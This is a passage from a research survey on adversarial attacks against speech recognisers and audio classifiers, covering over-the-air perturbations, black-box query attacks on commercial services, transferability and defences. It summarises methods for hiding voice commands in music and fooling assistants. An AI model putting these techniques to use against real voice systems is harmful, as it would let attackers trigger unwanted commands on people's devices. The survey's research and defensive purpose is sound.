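Loudspeakers and microphones strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020), in *Metamorph*, isolated this effect by playing Carlini and Wagner's examples in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs echoes. Even from half a metre away, every transcript contained wrong characters. The loudspeaker was good, so the phones' microphones probably caused most of the distortion. Between 2 and 4 kHz, an iPhone 8's response varied by 6 dB and a Galaxy S7's by 3 dB. Manufacturers design phone microphones for speech, though, so the overall curves were similar, and an attacker can partly compensate for them.

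Echoes are harder to predict. A microphone records the direct sound followed by copies that have bounced off walls and furniture. If x is the sound played and h is the room impulse response, the recording is approximately the convolution

y(n) = Σ h(m) · x(n − m), summed over m.

Suppose one echo, half as strong as the direct sound, travels 34 centimetres further and so arrives a millisecond late. At 1,000 Hz that delay is one full cycle, so the echo adds to the direct sound and raises the amplitude to 1.5 times the original. At 500 Hz it is half a cycle, so the echo subtracts and halves the amplitude. Two parts of a perturbation that started out equally strong now differ by a factor of three. Moving the phone changes the delay, and therefore which frequencies are strengthened or weakened. Close to the loudspeaker the direct sound dominates, but eight metres away the reflections are much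 stronger relative to it, and Carlini and Wagner's examples never worked at that distance.

Distance also makes the sound quieter, but this alone does little to weaken the attack because recognisers usually adjust the volume. Background noise matters more, though an attacker can wait for a quiet moment. In tests without playback, Chen and colleagues found that recognisers still output nearly all of the intended characters when the noise was more than 26 dB below the adversarial example. When the noise was other people talking, the results worsened rapidly as this gap narrowed from 26 to 22 dB.

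The attacker also can't know where the recogniser will cut the recording into frames. A perturbation fitted to one set of boundaries may fail if the recording starts a few milliseconds earlier. Compression is a separate problem because a codec discards information, and convolution describes only linear changes.

### Optimising for many rooms at once

The standard answer is expectation over transformation, which researchers first used to make physical objects that fool image classifiers from many angles. For audio, the attacker solves

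minimise E[ℓ(h ∗ (x + δ) + w, t)] such that |δ| ≤ ε.

Here ∗ means convolution, w is random noise, ℓ is the recogniser's loss for the target sentence t, ε limits the perturbation's peak, and E is the average over random rooms and noise. The attacker cannot compute this average exactly, so at each step they draw one or more rooms, simulate playback there, and change δ in the direction that lowers the loss. A perturbation that depends on 500 Hz will fail in rooms that cancel 500 Hz, so the optimiser has to find one that still works when a room cancels some frequencies, and it usually has to be louder.

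The gradient is easy to compute, because increasing sample m of the played sound by one unit changes sample n of the recording by h(n − m). *Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the room as an extra first layer of the neural network, then removes that layer for the real attack, when a physical room replaces it. The impulse responses can come from public collections of measurements or from a simulator that calculates them from the room's size, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time (how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB).

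### Songs and short phrases

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, hid commands in songs so that a radio station or online video could deliver them. They attacked Kaldi, and during the optimisation they added random noise to represent the noise and distortion of the equipment, but they did not simulate echoes.

They played two commands of ten and twelve words through three loudspeakers in a large meeting room, recorded them on an iPhone 1.5 metres away, and passed the recordings to Kaldi. They report success rates of 60% to 96%, but these are shares of words rather than of whole commands. An attack using the ten-word command "Echo, ask Capital One to make a credit card payment" would score 90% even if Kaldi got one word wrong every time and never produced the full command.

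The songs made for playback were also much noisier, with an SNR below 2 dB, compared with 14 to 18.6 dB for those fed directly to Kaldi. At 1.7 dB, the perturbation has about two-thirds of the song's power. On average, 65% of listeners heard something abnormal in the playback songs, though none identified the command and many blamed the loudspeaker. Yuan and colleagues put a clip on YouTube, and a commercial phone app still recognised "open the door" from up to half a metre, so a perturbation of this strength can survive online distribution.

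Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, simulated echoes during optimisation using 615 measured impulse responses. They also added noise and kept the perturbation within a band of frequencies that ordinary equipment reproduces. They hid three target phrases for DeepSpeech, "hello world", "ok google" and "open the door", in each of two pieces of music. Each of the six examples worked in all ten playings from half a metre, and they worked just as well over FM radio.

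The perfect score is partly due to selection. For each example, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times and reported the one with the quietest perturbation that always worked, so they chose the examples in the same room where they tested them. Even so, the SNR ranged from only 0.2 to 13.4 dB. The perturbation could be quieter if some failures were acceptable. "Ok google" in a pop song needed an SNR as low as 2.6 dB to work every time, but at 8.7 dB it still worked in nine of ten playings through the loudspeaker and seven of ten over the radio.

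Simulating echoes with the impulse responses allowed the perturbation for "hello world" to be roughly 14 to 16 dB quieter. Without them, the attack worked only when the perturbation was louder than the music. Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, depending on the clip. Nobody made out the phrase, and when listeners had to pick it from a list of eight, they did no better than guessing.

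### Whole sentences in simulated rooms

Qin and colleagues targeted whole sentences. They optimised their examples over 1,000 simulated rooms, then tested them on Lingvo in 100 others, using 100 recordings. Their success rate is the share of transcripts that exactly match the intended sentence.

| Audio | Exact transcript in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 31% | 6% |
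| Examples not built for rooms | 0% | – |
| Examples built for rooms | 63% to 65% | 100% |
| Examples built for rooms, with masking | 50% | 83% |

Making the examples robust to rooms required a perturbation that every listener could hear. Masking hid it from about one listener in six and reduced the success rate by more than a fifth. For 19% of the examples, the optimiser found no masked version that worked reliably even in the training rooms. The system still recognised the attacker's sentences better than ordinary speech in echoing rooms, because only the attacker's sentences had been optimised for room acoustics.

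Attacks also succeed more easily in a simulated room than in a real one. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, by Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, describes an attack that generates new simulated rooms at every step of the optimisation. In simulation, it produced "Please open the door" correctly 86% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% when the attack reused a fixed set of 32 impulse responses. In a real office, with the microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker, the 86% success rate fell to zero.

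They suspected that their simulation left out too much of how the loudspeaker and microphone change the sound. Matching the simulated reverberation time more closely to the office raised the success rate to 8.4%, and two of the 50 recordings then worked every time. But they found the right range of reverberation times by testing several ranges in the office, which an attacker often could not do.

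### Real rooms at greater distances

*Imperio* tested attacks in real rooms, again with Kaldi. In a laboratory with adjustable echoes, the best settings produced the exact target sentence from 5 of 20 clips. When Schönherr and colleagues raised the reverberation time from 0.42 to 0.65 seconds, only the version of the attack that simulated the longest echoes still worked, on 2 of 20 clips, and it needed louder perturbations. At 0.42 seconds, that version was also the only one that worked with masking, again on 2 of 20 clips. The unmasked attack worked on 2 of 20 clips in a lecture room, 1 in a meeting room and 1 in an office. One clip worked even with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open.

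Schönherr and colleagues also tailored some examples to the laboratory and concluded that examples built for rooms in general were clearly better. The general examples had a lower WER against the attacker's sentence for speech, music and birdsong. But each kind produced the exact sentence from six of 60 clips, so neither was better for an attacker who needs the whole command. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' office, by contrast, knowing something about the room helped. The two groups used different recognisers and equipment, which may explain the disagreement.

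*Metamorph* was much more dependable, although its targets were only one to five words long and its recogniser was DeepSpeech. Chen and colleagues started with expectation over transformation, using 370 measured impulse responses from 21 combinations of room, distance and equipment. They found that the perturbation had become too closely fitted to those measurements. To correct this, they trained a second network, a discriminator, to work out from the audio features which of the 21 settings had produced a recording. They then minimised

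L = L_ctc − β · L_d,

where L_ctc is DeepSpeech's average loss for the target, L_d is the discriminator's loss and β sets their relative weight. The minus sign rewards a perturbation that makes the settings hard to tell apart, and such a perturbation is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one room. A further term penalised examples whose transcripts changed easily when the researchers added noise.

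They also made a quieter version, which alters less of the recording and shapes the perturbation to resemble a background sound such as music. These are the shares of playings in an office that gave the exact target, with nothing between the loudspeaker and the phone:

| Distance | Random rooms only | With discriminator | Quieter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 m | about 60% | 100% | over 90% |
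| 3 m | 0% | 100% | over 90% |
| 5 m | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 m | 0% | 50% | 5% |

At six metres, the version with the discriminator still worked 90% of the time. It also worked more than 85% of the time at 11 of 20 positions where a wall or partition blocked the direct path, while the quieter version mostly failed there. Success also varied by phone. At five metres, the attack almost always worked on an iPhone and a Samsung but only about 65% of the time on a cheaper Nexus.

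Listeners in the paper's own test usually noticed the added noise, although the paper calls the commands "inaudible". When fifty volunteers heard each adversarial example straight after the original, they judged only 2% to 12% of the examples identical to it. When they heard single clips in random order, they took 20% to 42% of the adversarial examples for originals, compared with 89% of the real originals. Most thought the noise came from a poor microphone or a cheap loudspeaker, and hardly anyone heard different words, which is enough for an attacker who only needs to hide the command.

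### Interfering with live speech

All the attacks above start with a recording that the attacker has in advance. *Metamorph* needed five to seven hours to prepare six seconds of audio, which is too slow for live speech. To attack a live speaker, the attacker needs a universal perturbation, one that is prepared before the victim speaks and works on many different recordings.

Timing also matters much more with live speech. When the attacker plays a finished recording, the host and the perturbation leave the same loudspeaker together and stay aligned. A live voice and a perturbation reach the microphone by different paths. A perturbation meant to cancel a 1,000 Hz component of the voice will strengthen it instead if it arrives half a millisecond late, a delay caused by only 17 centimetres of extra distance. No attacker can control a conversation that precisely, so the perturbation has to work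 without exact alignment.

One way to write the problem is

minimise E[ℓ(h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ δ_τ, t)],

where h₁ is the path from the speaker's mouth to the microphone, h₂ is the path from the loudspeaker, and δ_τ is the perturbation delayed by a random time τ. The average now covers different utterances and delays as well as different rooms. The optimiser can no longer rely on sounds that happen to be in one recording, which explains why universal perturbations tend to be louder or less exact.

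In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) showed that a single perturbation could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe most speech. It also worked to a significant extent on a recogniser with a different design, which they had not used to make the perturbation. The attack was untargeted, and they described the perturbation as only "quasi-imperceptible". Forcing a particular sentence is harder. The universal perturbation that Lu and colleagues made, described earlier, worked on an attention model but never on a CTC model.

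In AdvPulse (2020), Li, Wu and colleagues attacked live speech without having to synchronise with it. They optimised a perturbation lasting less than a second over many utterances and random delays, shaped it to resemble a sound from the surroundings, and allowed for playback in a room. They tested it on systems that choose from a fixed list of commands or speakers, so the work does not show that recognisers that transcribe whole sentences are equally vulnerable.

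Work on universal perturbations has continued, partly because attacks on individual recordings are still too slow for real-time use, as *DUAP* (2026) notes. *DUAP* uses one perturbation to target speech recognition and speaker recognition at the same time.

### Recent tests, and the remaining trade-off

Protopopov's *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* tested a newer recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, with a small portable loudspeaker and a laptop's microphone. The optimisation used more than 700 simulated rooms at every step, together with random time shifts and a filter that imitates the equipment. The best example produced the exact target transcription in four of ten playings, with a word error rate of 9% against the target.

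Leaving out parts of the simulation reduced the success rate. Without the equipment filter the attack worked in two of ten plays, and without time shifts it worked in one. Without simulated rooms it never worked, and the WER rose to 87%. With only ten plays each, the drop from four successes to two could easily be chance, but the effect of the rooms is clear.

Unexpectedly, masking seemed to make the attack more reliable. When Protopopov applied a mild penalty for exceeding the masking threshold, four of ten playbacks produced the exact target, compared with none without the penalty. However, the longer optimisation alone could have caused the improvement, because the program raised the penalty only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, and the masked example took 11.5 hours to make instead of one. The perturbation still sounded like noise, and the computing time grew so quickly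 with stronger masking that Protopopov stopped before reaching an inaudible version.

An attack through an ordinary loudspeaker can therefore be fairly reliable over a few metres, at least when the command is short and the attacker knows the recogniser's weights. It can also keep listeners from understanding the command, but no attack in these tests was both that reliable and inaudible. Ultrasound comes closer to being both. The attack in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* succeeded 76% of the time on average across five voice assistants, with a range of 8.85 metres. However, it needs a special transmitter near the victim, whereas a song or video can reach thousands of devices through loudspeakers their owners already have.

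## Attacking recognisers whose internals are unknown

Most of the perturbations described so far depend on the recogniser's weights, which companies such as Google keep secret. An attacker without the weights can send altered recordings to the recogniser and learn from its answers. This has made commercial services transcribe recordings as sentences the attacker chose, but usually after thousands of queries for each recording. The attacker can also build an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hope that it transfers to the target. This takes few queries or none, but researchers have disagreed since 2020 about when it works.

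### Searching with the recogniser's scores

An attacker who works by trial and error needs to know whether each change helped. If the recogniser returns the probability of every character in every frame, the attacker can compute the CTC loss for the target sentence and keep the changes that lower it. Commercial services return much less. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* reports that, in its 2021 tests, Google and Microsoft returned a transcript with a confidence score, while Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek returned only the transcript. It argues that a provider can easily hide the score because customers may have no use for it.

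In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) attacked DeepSpeech using its output probabilities but not its weights. They started with a genetic algorithm, which others had already used on classifiers of single spoken commands. The program makes many copies of the host recording, adds random noise above 7 kHz, where people hear less well, and computes the loss of each copy. It then picks parents from the best copies and builds each new copy from about half the samples of one parent and half of another. It adds more of this noise to the new copies and repeats the process.

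The program adds noise to more samples when progress stalls:

p_new = α · p_old + β / |current score − previous score|.

Here p is the probability of altering each sample, and α and β are constants. A small improvement makes the last term large, so the next copies differ more from their parents and have a better chance of escaping a dead end.

Random changes are useful while many different changes would help, but not when only a letter or two is still wrong. Once the transcript is within two edits of the target, the program estimates the gradient instead. It raises one sample by a small amount d, measures the loss again and divides the change in loss by d. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, so a full estimate would take 80,000 queries per step. Taori and colleagues estimated the gradient for only 100 randomly chosen samples per step.

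The attack was tested on 100 recordings from Common Voice, each with a target of two random common words. Within 3,000 rounds, DeepSpeech transcribed 35% of the recordings as exactly the target, and most of the failures were only a few letters off. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* later estimated that the attack used about 300,000 queries per example.

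Two other figures from the experiment are less impressive than they sound. Taori and colleagues report 94.6% similarity between the altered and original audio, but this is a correlation, and it corresponds to an SNR of only about 9 dB if the perturbation is unrelated to the original recording. They also report 89% similarity between the transcript and the target, but they divide the number of wrong letters by the length of the original transcript, which is usually longer than the two-word target, and this raises the score. The experiment also ran DeepSpeech with a greedy decoder, which is easier to fool than beam search.

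### Searching with only the transcript

An attacker who sees only the transcript learns little about progress. If the target is "open the door" and the service returns "the article is useless", the attacker can't tell whether the last change to the audio helped.

Occam, the main attack in the 2021 paper, avoids this problem by starting from the other end. The attacker takes synthetic speech of the command, which the service already transcribes as the target, and gradually makes it more like the host recording. The quantity to minimise is

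L(x′) = D(x′, x) if the service writes the target, and ∞ otherwise,

where x is the host recording, x′ is the current version and D is the distance between them. The search never accepts a wrong transcript, so it doesn't matter how wrong the transcript is.

Occam first moves the synthetic command as far towards the host recording as it can before the transcript changes. It then tries random steps, with a bias towards the host, and keeps each one that brings the clip closer without changing the transcript. It needs no query to reject a step that leads away from the host. It also learns which directions have worked and tries them more often. This learning works poorly with tens of thousands of samples at once, so it divides them into groups, works on one group at a time and changes the grouping as it goes.

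The researchers tried ten commands, such as "call my wife" and "turn off the light", on each of five services. They fed the files directly to the services and allowed 30,000 queries per example, or 10,000 on Google. Every attempt succeeded, but that was almost inevitable, because the search starts with a clip that works and never gives it up. The five other transcript-only methods in the comparison also succeeded every time. The useful comparison is how loud the perturbation still was at the end. The boundary attack, a method from research on images, was the best of the five:

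| Service | Returned a score? | SNR, boundary attack | SNR, Occam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | 6.8 dB | 15.3 dB |
| Microsoft | Yes | 8.7 dB | 10.7 dB |
| Alibaba | No | 9.3 dB | 17.8 dB |
| Tencent | No | 11.0 dB | 16.7 dB |
| iFlytek | No | 6.8 dB | 11.2 dB |

On average, Occam's perturbations had about a quarter of the power of the boundary attack's. They were still far louder than those of white-box attacks, which often reach signal-to-noise ratios of 30 to 40 dB on newer recognisers. Hiding the confidence score does not stop Occam, which never uses it. Limiting queries would do more. At one query a second, 30,000 queries take more than eight hours, and a provider might notice an account that sends thousands of nearly identical clips.

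### Spoiling a transcript in 15 queries

An attacker who only wants the transcript to be wrong needs far fewer queries. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, considered a dissident whose government transcribes phone calls and searches them for keywords. The title refers to one of their results, in which a recogniser transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

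One attack removes parts of the speech instead of adding a signal. It uses the discrete Fourier transform to split the recording into frequencies, deletes those weaker than a threshold and rebuilds the sound from the rest. The attacker raises the threshold if the recogniser still writes the right word, and otherwise lowers it to preserve the sound quality. Each query halves the remaining search range, so 15 queries are enough to choose among 32,768 thresholds. A second version splits the sound into components computed from the recording rather than into fixed frequencies.

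The researchers tested the attack on two of Google's recognisers, Facebook's Wit, DeepSpeech and CMU Sphinx, using recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. Less distortion than that of GSM, a codec used in older mobile networks, was enough to make each recogniser get at least 85% of the words wrong. Google's recogniser for telephone calls resisted the attack better than its ordinary one, perhaps because Google had trained it on noisy audio. In a separate test, 61 people transcribed a recorded conversation over the phone, and altering parts of it did not significantly affect how well they understood it.

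The words in the main test were spoken alone, so the recognisers had no context from neighbouring words. The evidence on transfer is also indirect. Abdullah and colleagues counted an example as transferable if it was distorted at least as much as the average successful example against another recogniser. This makes transfer plausible, but playing the example to the other recogniser would test it directly.

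An even cruder method needs no queries. In *Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021), Tay, Ng and colleagues reversed each recording and laid it quietly over the original. When the reversed copy was 10 dB quieter than the speech, DeepSpeech's WER rose from 13% to 63% and Kaldi's from 32% to 62%. Human listeners' WER also rose, from 7% to 28%. Only seven people took part, each hearing a different version, so one unusually careful listener could have changed the human results a lot.

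The same researchers ran examples made for DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's attack on the other recognisers. Kaldi's WER rose from 32% to 49% and Sphinx's from 35% to 85%. An example that fails to produce the attacker's sentence on a new recogniser can therefore still damage the transcript. But these examples were probably poor ones, because the WER on DeepSpeech itself was only 49%, and a successful targeted attack would have replaced most of the words.

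### Thousands of targeted examples that did not transfer

In *The Faults in our ASRs*, the survey whose taxonomy of attackers appears earlier, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested whether targeted adversarial examples transfer as readily for audio as for images. They made the conditions as favourable to the attacker as they could.

They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. They then trained nine more that also shared the same seed. For the attack, they chose 98 recordings that all the models transcribed correctly, and 11 target sentences such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". Carlini and Wagner's method produced 17,243 adversarial examples, some quiet and some deliberately loud.

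None of the 17,243 transferred, even to a model trained with the same seed. The target sentence did not even appear among the ten most likely transcripts. The researchers repeated the test with projected gradient descent, a simpler attack that can push an example further past the point where the transcript changes. That produced several hundred thousand more examples, and none of them transferred either. (The paper's total is 239,968, but its counts for the individual sentences add up to 304,261.)

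Adversarial examples did transfer when the target was nearly the original sentence. The researchers set the target to the recogniser's second most likely transcript, which might be "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". Quiet examples then transferred 6.5% of the time and loud ones 40%. For the third most likely transcript, the rates fell to 3% and 31%.

Abdullah and colleagues blamed poor transfer on graphics processors, which introduce small random differences during training. As a result, two models trained in exactly the same way end up with different boundaries between transcripts. This doesn't explain why transfer is so much rarer for speech than for images, since image models train on the same processors. A later study by some of the same researchers, published in 2022, looked for causes in the recognisers. According to Olivier and colleagues, it found that MFCC features,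 recurrent networks and large numbers of possible outputs hinder transfer. DeepSpeech has the first two, and any recogniser that writes whole sentences has an enormous number of possible outputs.

Chen and colleagues disagreed in their 2021 survey. They thought the examples had failed because they fitted one DeepSpeech model too closely, and that making the perturbation more robust matters more than having similar models. Their evidence was *CommanderSong*, whose examples were optimised with random noise on Kaldi and also fooled iFlytek's service. But those songs did not fool DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek was using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model, as it had before. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, might leave many of the old weaknesses in place.

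### Training a substitute for a commercial service

An attacker who can't find a similar model can try to train one. Devil's Whisper (2020) trains a substitute locally on synthetic speech of the attacker's commands, using the service's confidence scores to select the training clips. The attacker then builds adversarial examples on the substitute and tries them on the service. This takes about 1,500 queries, a twentieth of what Occam uses, but each substitute supports only the commands in its training data.

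The developers of Occam later repeated Devil's Whisper on the five services, with ten commands each. It succeeded with 5 commands on Google, 8 on Microsoft, 3 on Alibaba, 4 on Tencent and 7 on iFlytek, or 54% overall. The last three services gave no scores, so the developers had to skip the selection step there. As expected, the success rate was lower on those three (47%) than on the other two (65%), but with so few commands the difference could be chance. The developers also had less reason to get the best out of a competitor's method. Even so, the results show that targeted examples can transfer to a commercial service when the attacker prepares a suitable substitute.

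*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* also describes NI-Occam, which sends the target nothing before the attack. It uses Kaldi's gradients to work the features of a spoken command into music. Because the result contains something close to the command, it is closer to the garbled commands of 2015 and 2016 than to a perturbation that exploits one network. The researchers played the clips 15 centimetres from the device and allowed three tries. Six of ten commands worked on Siri, Cortana and iFlytek's assistant, and four of ten on Google Assistant and an Amazon Echo. Mixing the spoken command into the music, slightly louder, worked only 20% of the time.

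In a listening test with 37 volunteers, 4% to 12% could make out most of the command in NI-Occam's clips after one hearing, depending on the device, compared with more than 80% for the simple mixture. The volunteers thought someone was talking in a quarter to a third of their judgements of NI-Occam's clips.

These results describe old products. By 2021, Devil's Whisper already failed on updated versions of Siri. NI-Occam targeted Siri on an iPhone 11 running iOS 13, a first-generation Echo, and Cortana, which Microsoft has since withdrawn. The Kenansville results concern Google's and Facebook's services as they were in 2019. Apart from tests on voice agents built around language models, there seems to be no published test of these attacks on the commercial recognisers of 2025 or 2026. Occam's general method should still work on any service that accepts enough queries, but the number of queries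 needed and the SNR may differ.

### Self-supervised models share more weaknesses

In 2022, Olivier and colleagues found that targeted adversarial examples could transfer between speech recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, such as wav2vec 2.0, without the attacker training a substitute model or querying the target. These recognisers usually begin their training by predicting hidden parts of a recording.

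The surrogates were large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and the attack minimised the sum of their losses for the target sentence. Because the last perturbation might fit these two models too closely, the researchers kept the one from the whole run that worked best on a third model, data2vec. They made 85 examples with an average SNR of 30 dB and ran them on 12 other recognisers. The success rate in the table is one minus the WER against the target sentence, roughly the share of its words that appeared correctly in the transcript.

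| Recognisers | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of audiobook speech as the surrogates | 50% to 81% |
| WavLM, pretrained on a wider mixture of speech | 22% |
| A wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on Common Voice | 20% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% |

An attack can get half the words right without getting half the sentences right, and a command with one wrong word may do nothing. Still, this result is far better than the DeepSpeech experiments achieved, and the perturbations were much quieter than Occam's. Every pretrained model also lost the original sentence completely, with a WER of 100% or more against it. The other four models had WERs of 63% to 91%, so they resisted the attacker's sentence much better than they resisted errors in general.

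Because the 12 recognisers differed in many ways besides pretraining, the researchers isolated its effect by comparing versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without it, counting characters instead of words. Examples made on fully trained versions with pretraining produced 25% to 47% of the target characters on versions with different pretraining, but only 7% to 11% on versions with none. Examples made on versions without pretraining produced 2% to 4% on the pretrained ones. The versions without pretraining were also less accurate recognisers, but this does not seem to explain the gap, because pretrained versions with similarly poor accuracy, fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of transcribed speech, were still easy to fool.

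Olivier and colleagues explain this by the features that two models share. A recogniser trained only to transcribe can ignore much of the signal because speech is redundant, so two such recognisers may rely on different parts of it. A model trained to predict missing audio needs to learn nearly everything in the signal, so two such models probably share more features. A perturbation that exploits those shared features will work on both. Olivier and colleagues did not measure the overlap directly.

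They did test a related idea, that a more precise target needs more overlap. In an experiment with images, they specified the most likely label, the second most likely, the third and so on. Transfer fell from more than 30% to about 10%, which is chance level, while the attack still worked over 95% of the time on the original model. They then tried an easy target on speech, adding the word "But" to the start of the transcript. Among five small recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, these examples transferred 18% of the time. Abdullah's group similarly found that on DeepSpeech only targets close to the original sentence transferred.

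Chen and colleagues were partly right about overfitting. Olivier and colleagues left dropout on during the attack. Dropout randomly disables parts of the surrogate at each step, which keeps the perturbation from depending on any one of them. Without dropout, the attack reached its target faster on the surrogate but did much worse on other models. But with dropout and no pretraining, targeted examples did not transfer. Transfer seems to require both a robust perturbation and a target model with features similar to the surrogate's.

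### Untargeted transfer in 2026

For an attacker who only wants errors, transfer is now a serious threat. Liao and colleagues change the features of the speech instead of adding a perturbation to the waveform. Their attack computes

x′ = V(E(x) + η),

where E is WavLM, which turns the recording into features, V is a vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound, and η is the change to the features. The attacker adjusts η until Whisper-small, the surrogate, can no longer transcribe the result. Two penalties discourage jittery features and extra high-frequency sound.

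On English audiobooks, the attack raised Whisper-small's word error rate (WER) from 4.8% to 75.4%. On the same adversarial clips, the WER was 53.0% for Whisper-large, 42.1% for wav2vec 2.0 and 39.8% for HuBERT. On average, the WER on other models was 26.6 points higher than with the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. After four kinds of adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples, Whisper-small's WER under the attack was still between 67% and 71%, compared with 30% to 39% under the best of the older attacks.

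The comparison is not quite even, because the older attacks limit how much each sample can change, while this one limits only the change to the features, and the vocoder may alter every sample. Still, a defence designed for small additions to the waveform misses such attacks. The results also fit the explanation based on shared features, although they show that the surrogate doesn't need self-supervised pretraining, since Whisper was trained on transcribed speech.

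In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) studied a more common situation, in which an organisation fine-tunes a public recogniser such as Whisper on its own recordings and keeps the result private. The attacker has the public model but never queries the private one. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public models for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Untargeted perturbations made on the public models, with an SNR of at least 27 dB, raised the private models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. Fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the weakness. These results make the suspicion about iFlytek and Kaldi more plausible, although those songs carried chosen commands, which are harder to transfer.

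Their defence makes use of what the attacker doesn't know. For a small perturbation of size ε, the attacker's best choice on the public model is some direction u. On the private model it raises the loss by about

ε · (g · u),

where g is the private model's own gradient. Suppose there were only two samples, with g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0). The transferred perturbation would raise the loss by 3ε, while an attacker who knew g could raise it by 5ε. Ordinary adversarial training tries to make all of g small, which is hard for a model that has to write long stretches of text. TransferBreaker trains the private model on examples made for the public one, which mainly reduces the 3. It also keeps the private model's internal representation of an altered recording close to the public model's representation of the clean one.

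An attacker who knows about the defence can apply the same training to the public model with other data and use the result as the surrogate. The resulting examples still fooled the first version of TransferBreaker, so Nafez and colleagues added training examples that combine the gradients of the public and private models. This helped considerably against the informed attacker but reduced protection somewhat against one who uses only the public model. Against that simpler attack, the complete defence reduced the average WER from 92.6% to 27.8%.

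## Attacks on classifiers of keywords, sounds and music

A classifier is easier to attack than a recogniser that writes sentences, because the attacker has no alignment to choose and no decoder to get past. Methods from image research therefore need few changes. If z_j is the score of label j and t is the label the attacker wants, the attacker can minimise a margin loss much like the one Carlini and Wagner used for each frame:

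max( max over j ≠ t of z_j − z_t, −κ ).

Suppose a classifier scores a recording 5 for "dog bark", 3 for "siren" and 2 for "gunshot", and the attacker wants "gunshot". The loss is 5 − 2 = 3. When it falls below zero, the classifier outputs "gunshot". The constant κ sets how far the target's score must exceed the highest other score before the optimiser stops widening the gap.

A short list of labels also makes success rates look better. A classifier that picked among ten labels at random would output the attacker's label 10% of the time, so a targeted success rate of 15% is weak evidence that an attack works.

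### Spoken keywords

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a small convolutional network that recognises single words such as "yes", "left" and "stop". The network is 90% accurate. Their attacker sees the probability of every label but not the weights. They chose a genetic algorithm because they thought there was no efficient way to compute gradients through the MFCC front end, although Carlini and Wagner computed such gradients in the same year.

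The program breeds noisy copies of a clip, as does the search that Taori and colleagues later used on DeepSpeech. The noise changes only the lowest 8 of a sample's 16 bits, so no sample moves by more than 255. The program picks parents at random, with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the classifier's probability for the target word and T is a constant. If T is 0.05, a copy with a target probability of 0.2 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to become a parent as one with 0.1. The search ends when the target word has the highest probability, or after 500 rounds.

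Alzantot and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake each of 500 clips for each of nine other words, and 87% of these 4,500 attempts succeeded. The median time was 37 seconds. When any wrong word counted as success, the attack always worked. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) reran the targeted attack with the same limit of 500 rounds, and 1,672 of 1,800 clips (93%) made the network output some wrong word.

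In a listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They chose the original word 89% of the time, the attacker's word 0.6% of the time and something else 9.4% of the time. Alzantot and colleagues give no figures for unaltered clips, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes the noise caused. They also did not ask listeners whether they heard noise. A change of 255 is 42 dB below the loudest sample a 16-bit file can hold, but only 21 dB below the peak of a quiet clip that reaches 3,000. All the clips went into the classifier as files.

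### Music genres, and spectrograms that no sound can have

Three years earlier, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, had attacked classifiers of music genre. They doubted that these systems had learned much about music. One system classified 81% of the excerpts correctly in GTZAN, a standard collection of ten genres, when they split the excerpts at random into training and test data. Its accuracy fell to 49% when they removed faulty recordings and made sure that no artist appeared in both sets.

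The attack followed the gradient to try to make a network assign ten recordings, including the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses", to each of ten genres in turn with at least 90% confidence. It failed in only one case, and the average SNR was 26.8 dB. The perturbations were audible but slight, and the melody, rhythm and lyrics stayed the same.

The attack's success depended heavily on the type of network. On a collection of Latin music, it lowered the accuracy of a network that classifies one 46-millisecond frame at a time from 63% to 3%, at an average SNR of 37.8 dB. The accuracy of a convolutional network that processes 2.35 seconds at once fell from 63% to 21%, and only with much louder perturbations, at 9.6 dB.

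Both networks take a spectrogram, a grid of magnitudes with one column per frame. An attacker can set each pixel of an image freely, but can't do the same with the values in a spectrogram, because neighbouring frames overlap and share samples. Take a clip of three samples, a, b and c, cut into the frames (a, b) and (b, c). The Fourier transform of (a, b) has the magnitudes |a + b| and |a − b|. Suppose an attacker wants magnitudes of 0 and 0 in the first frame, and 2 and 0 in the second. The first frame requires b to be 0, but the second requires it to be 1 or −1, so no sound has this spectrogram.

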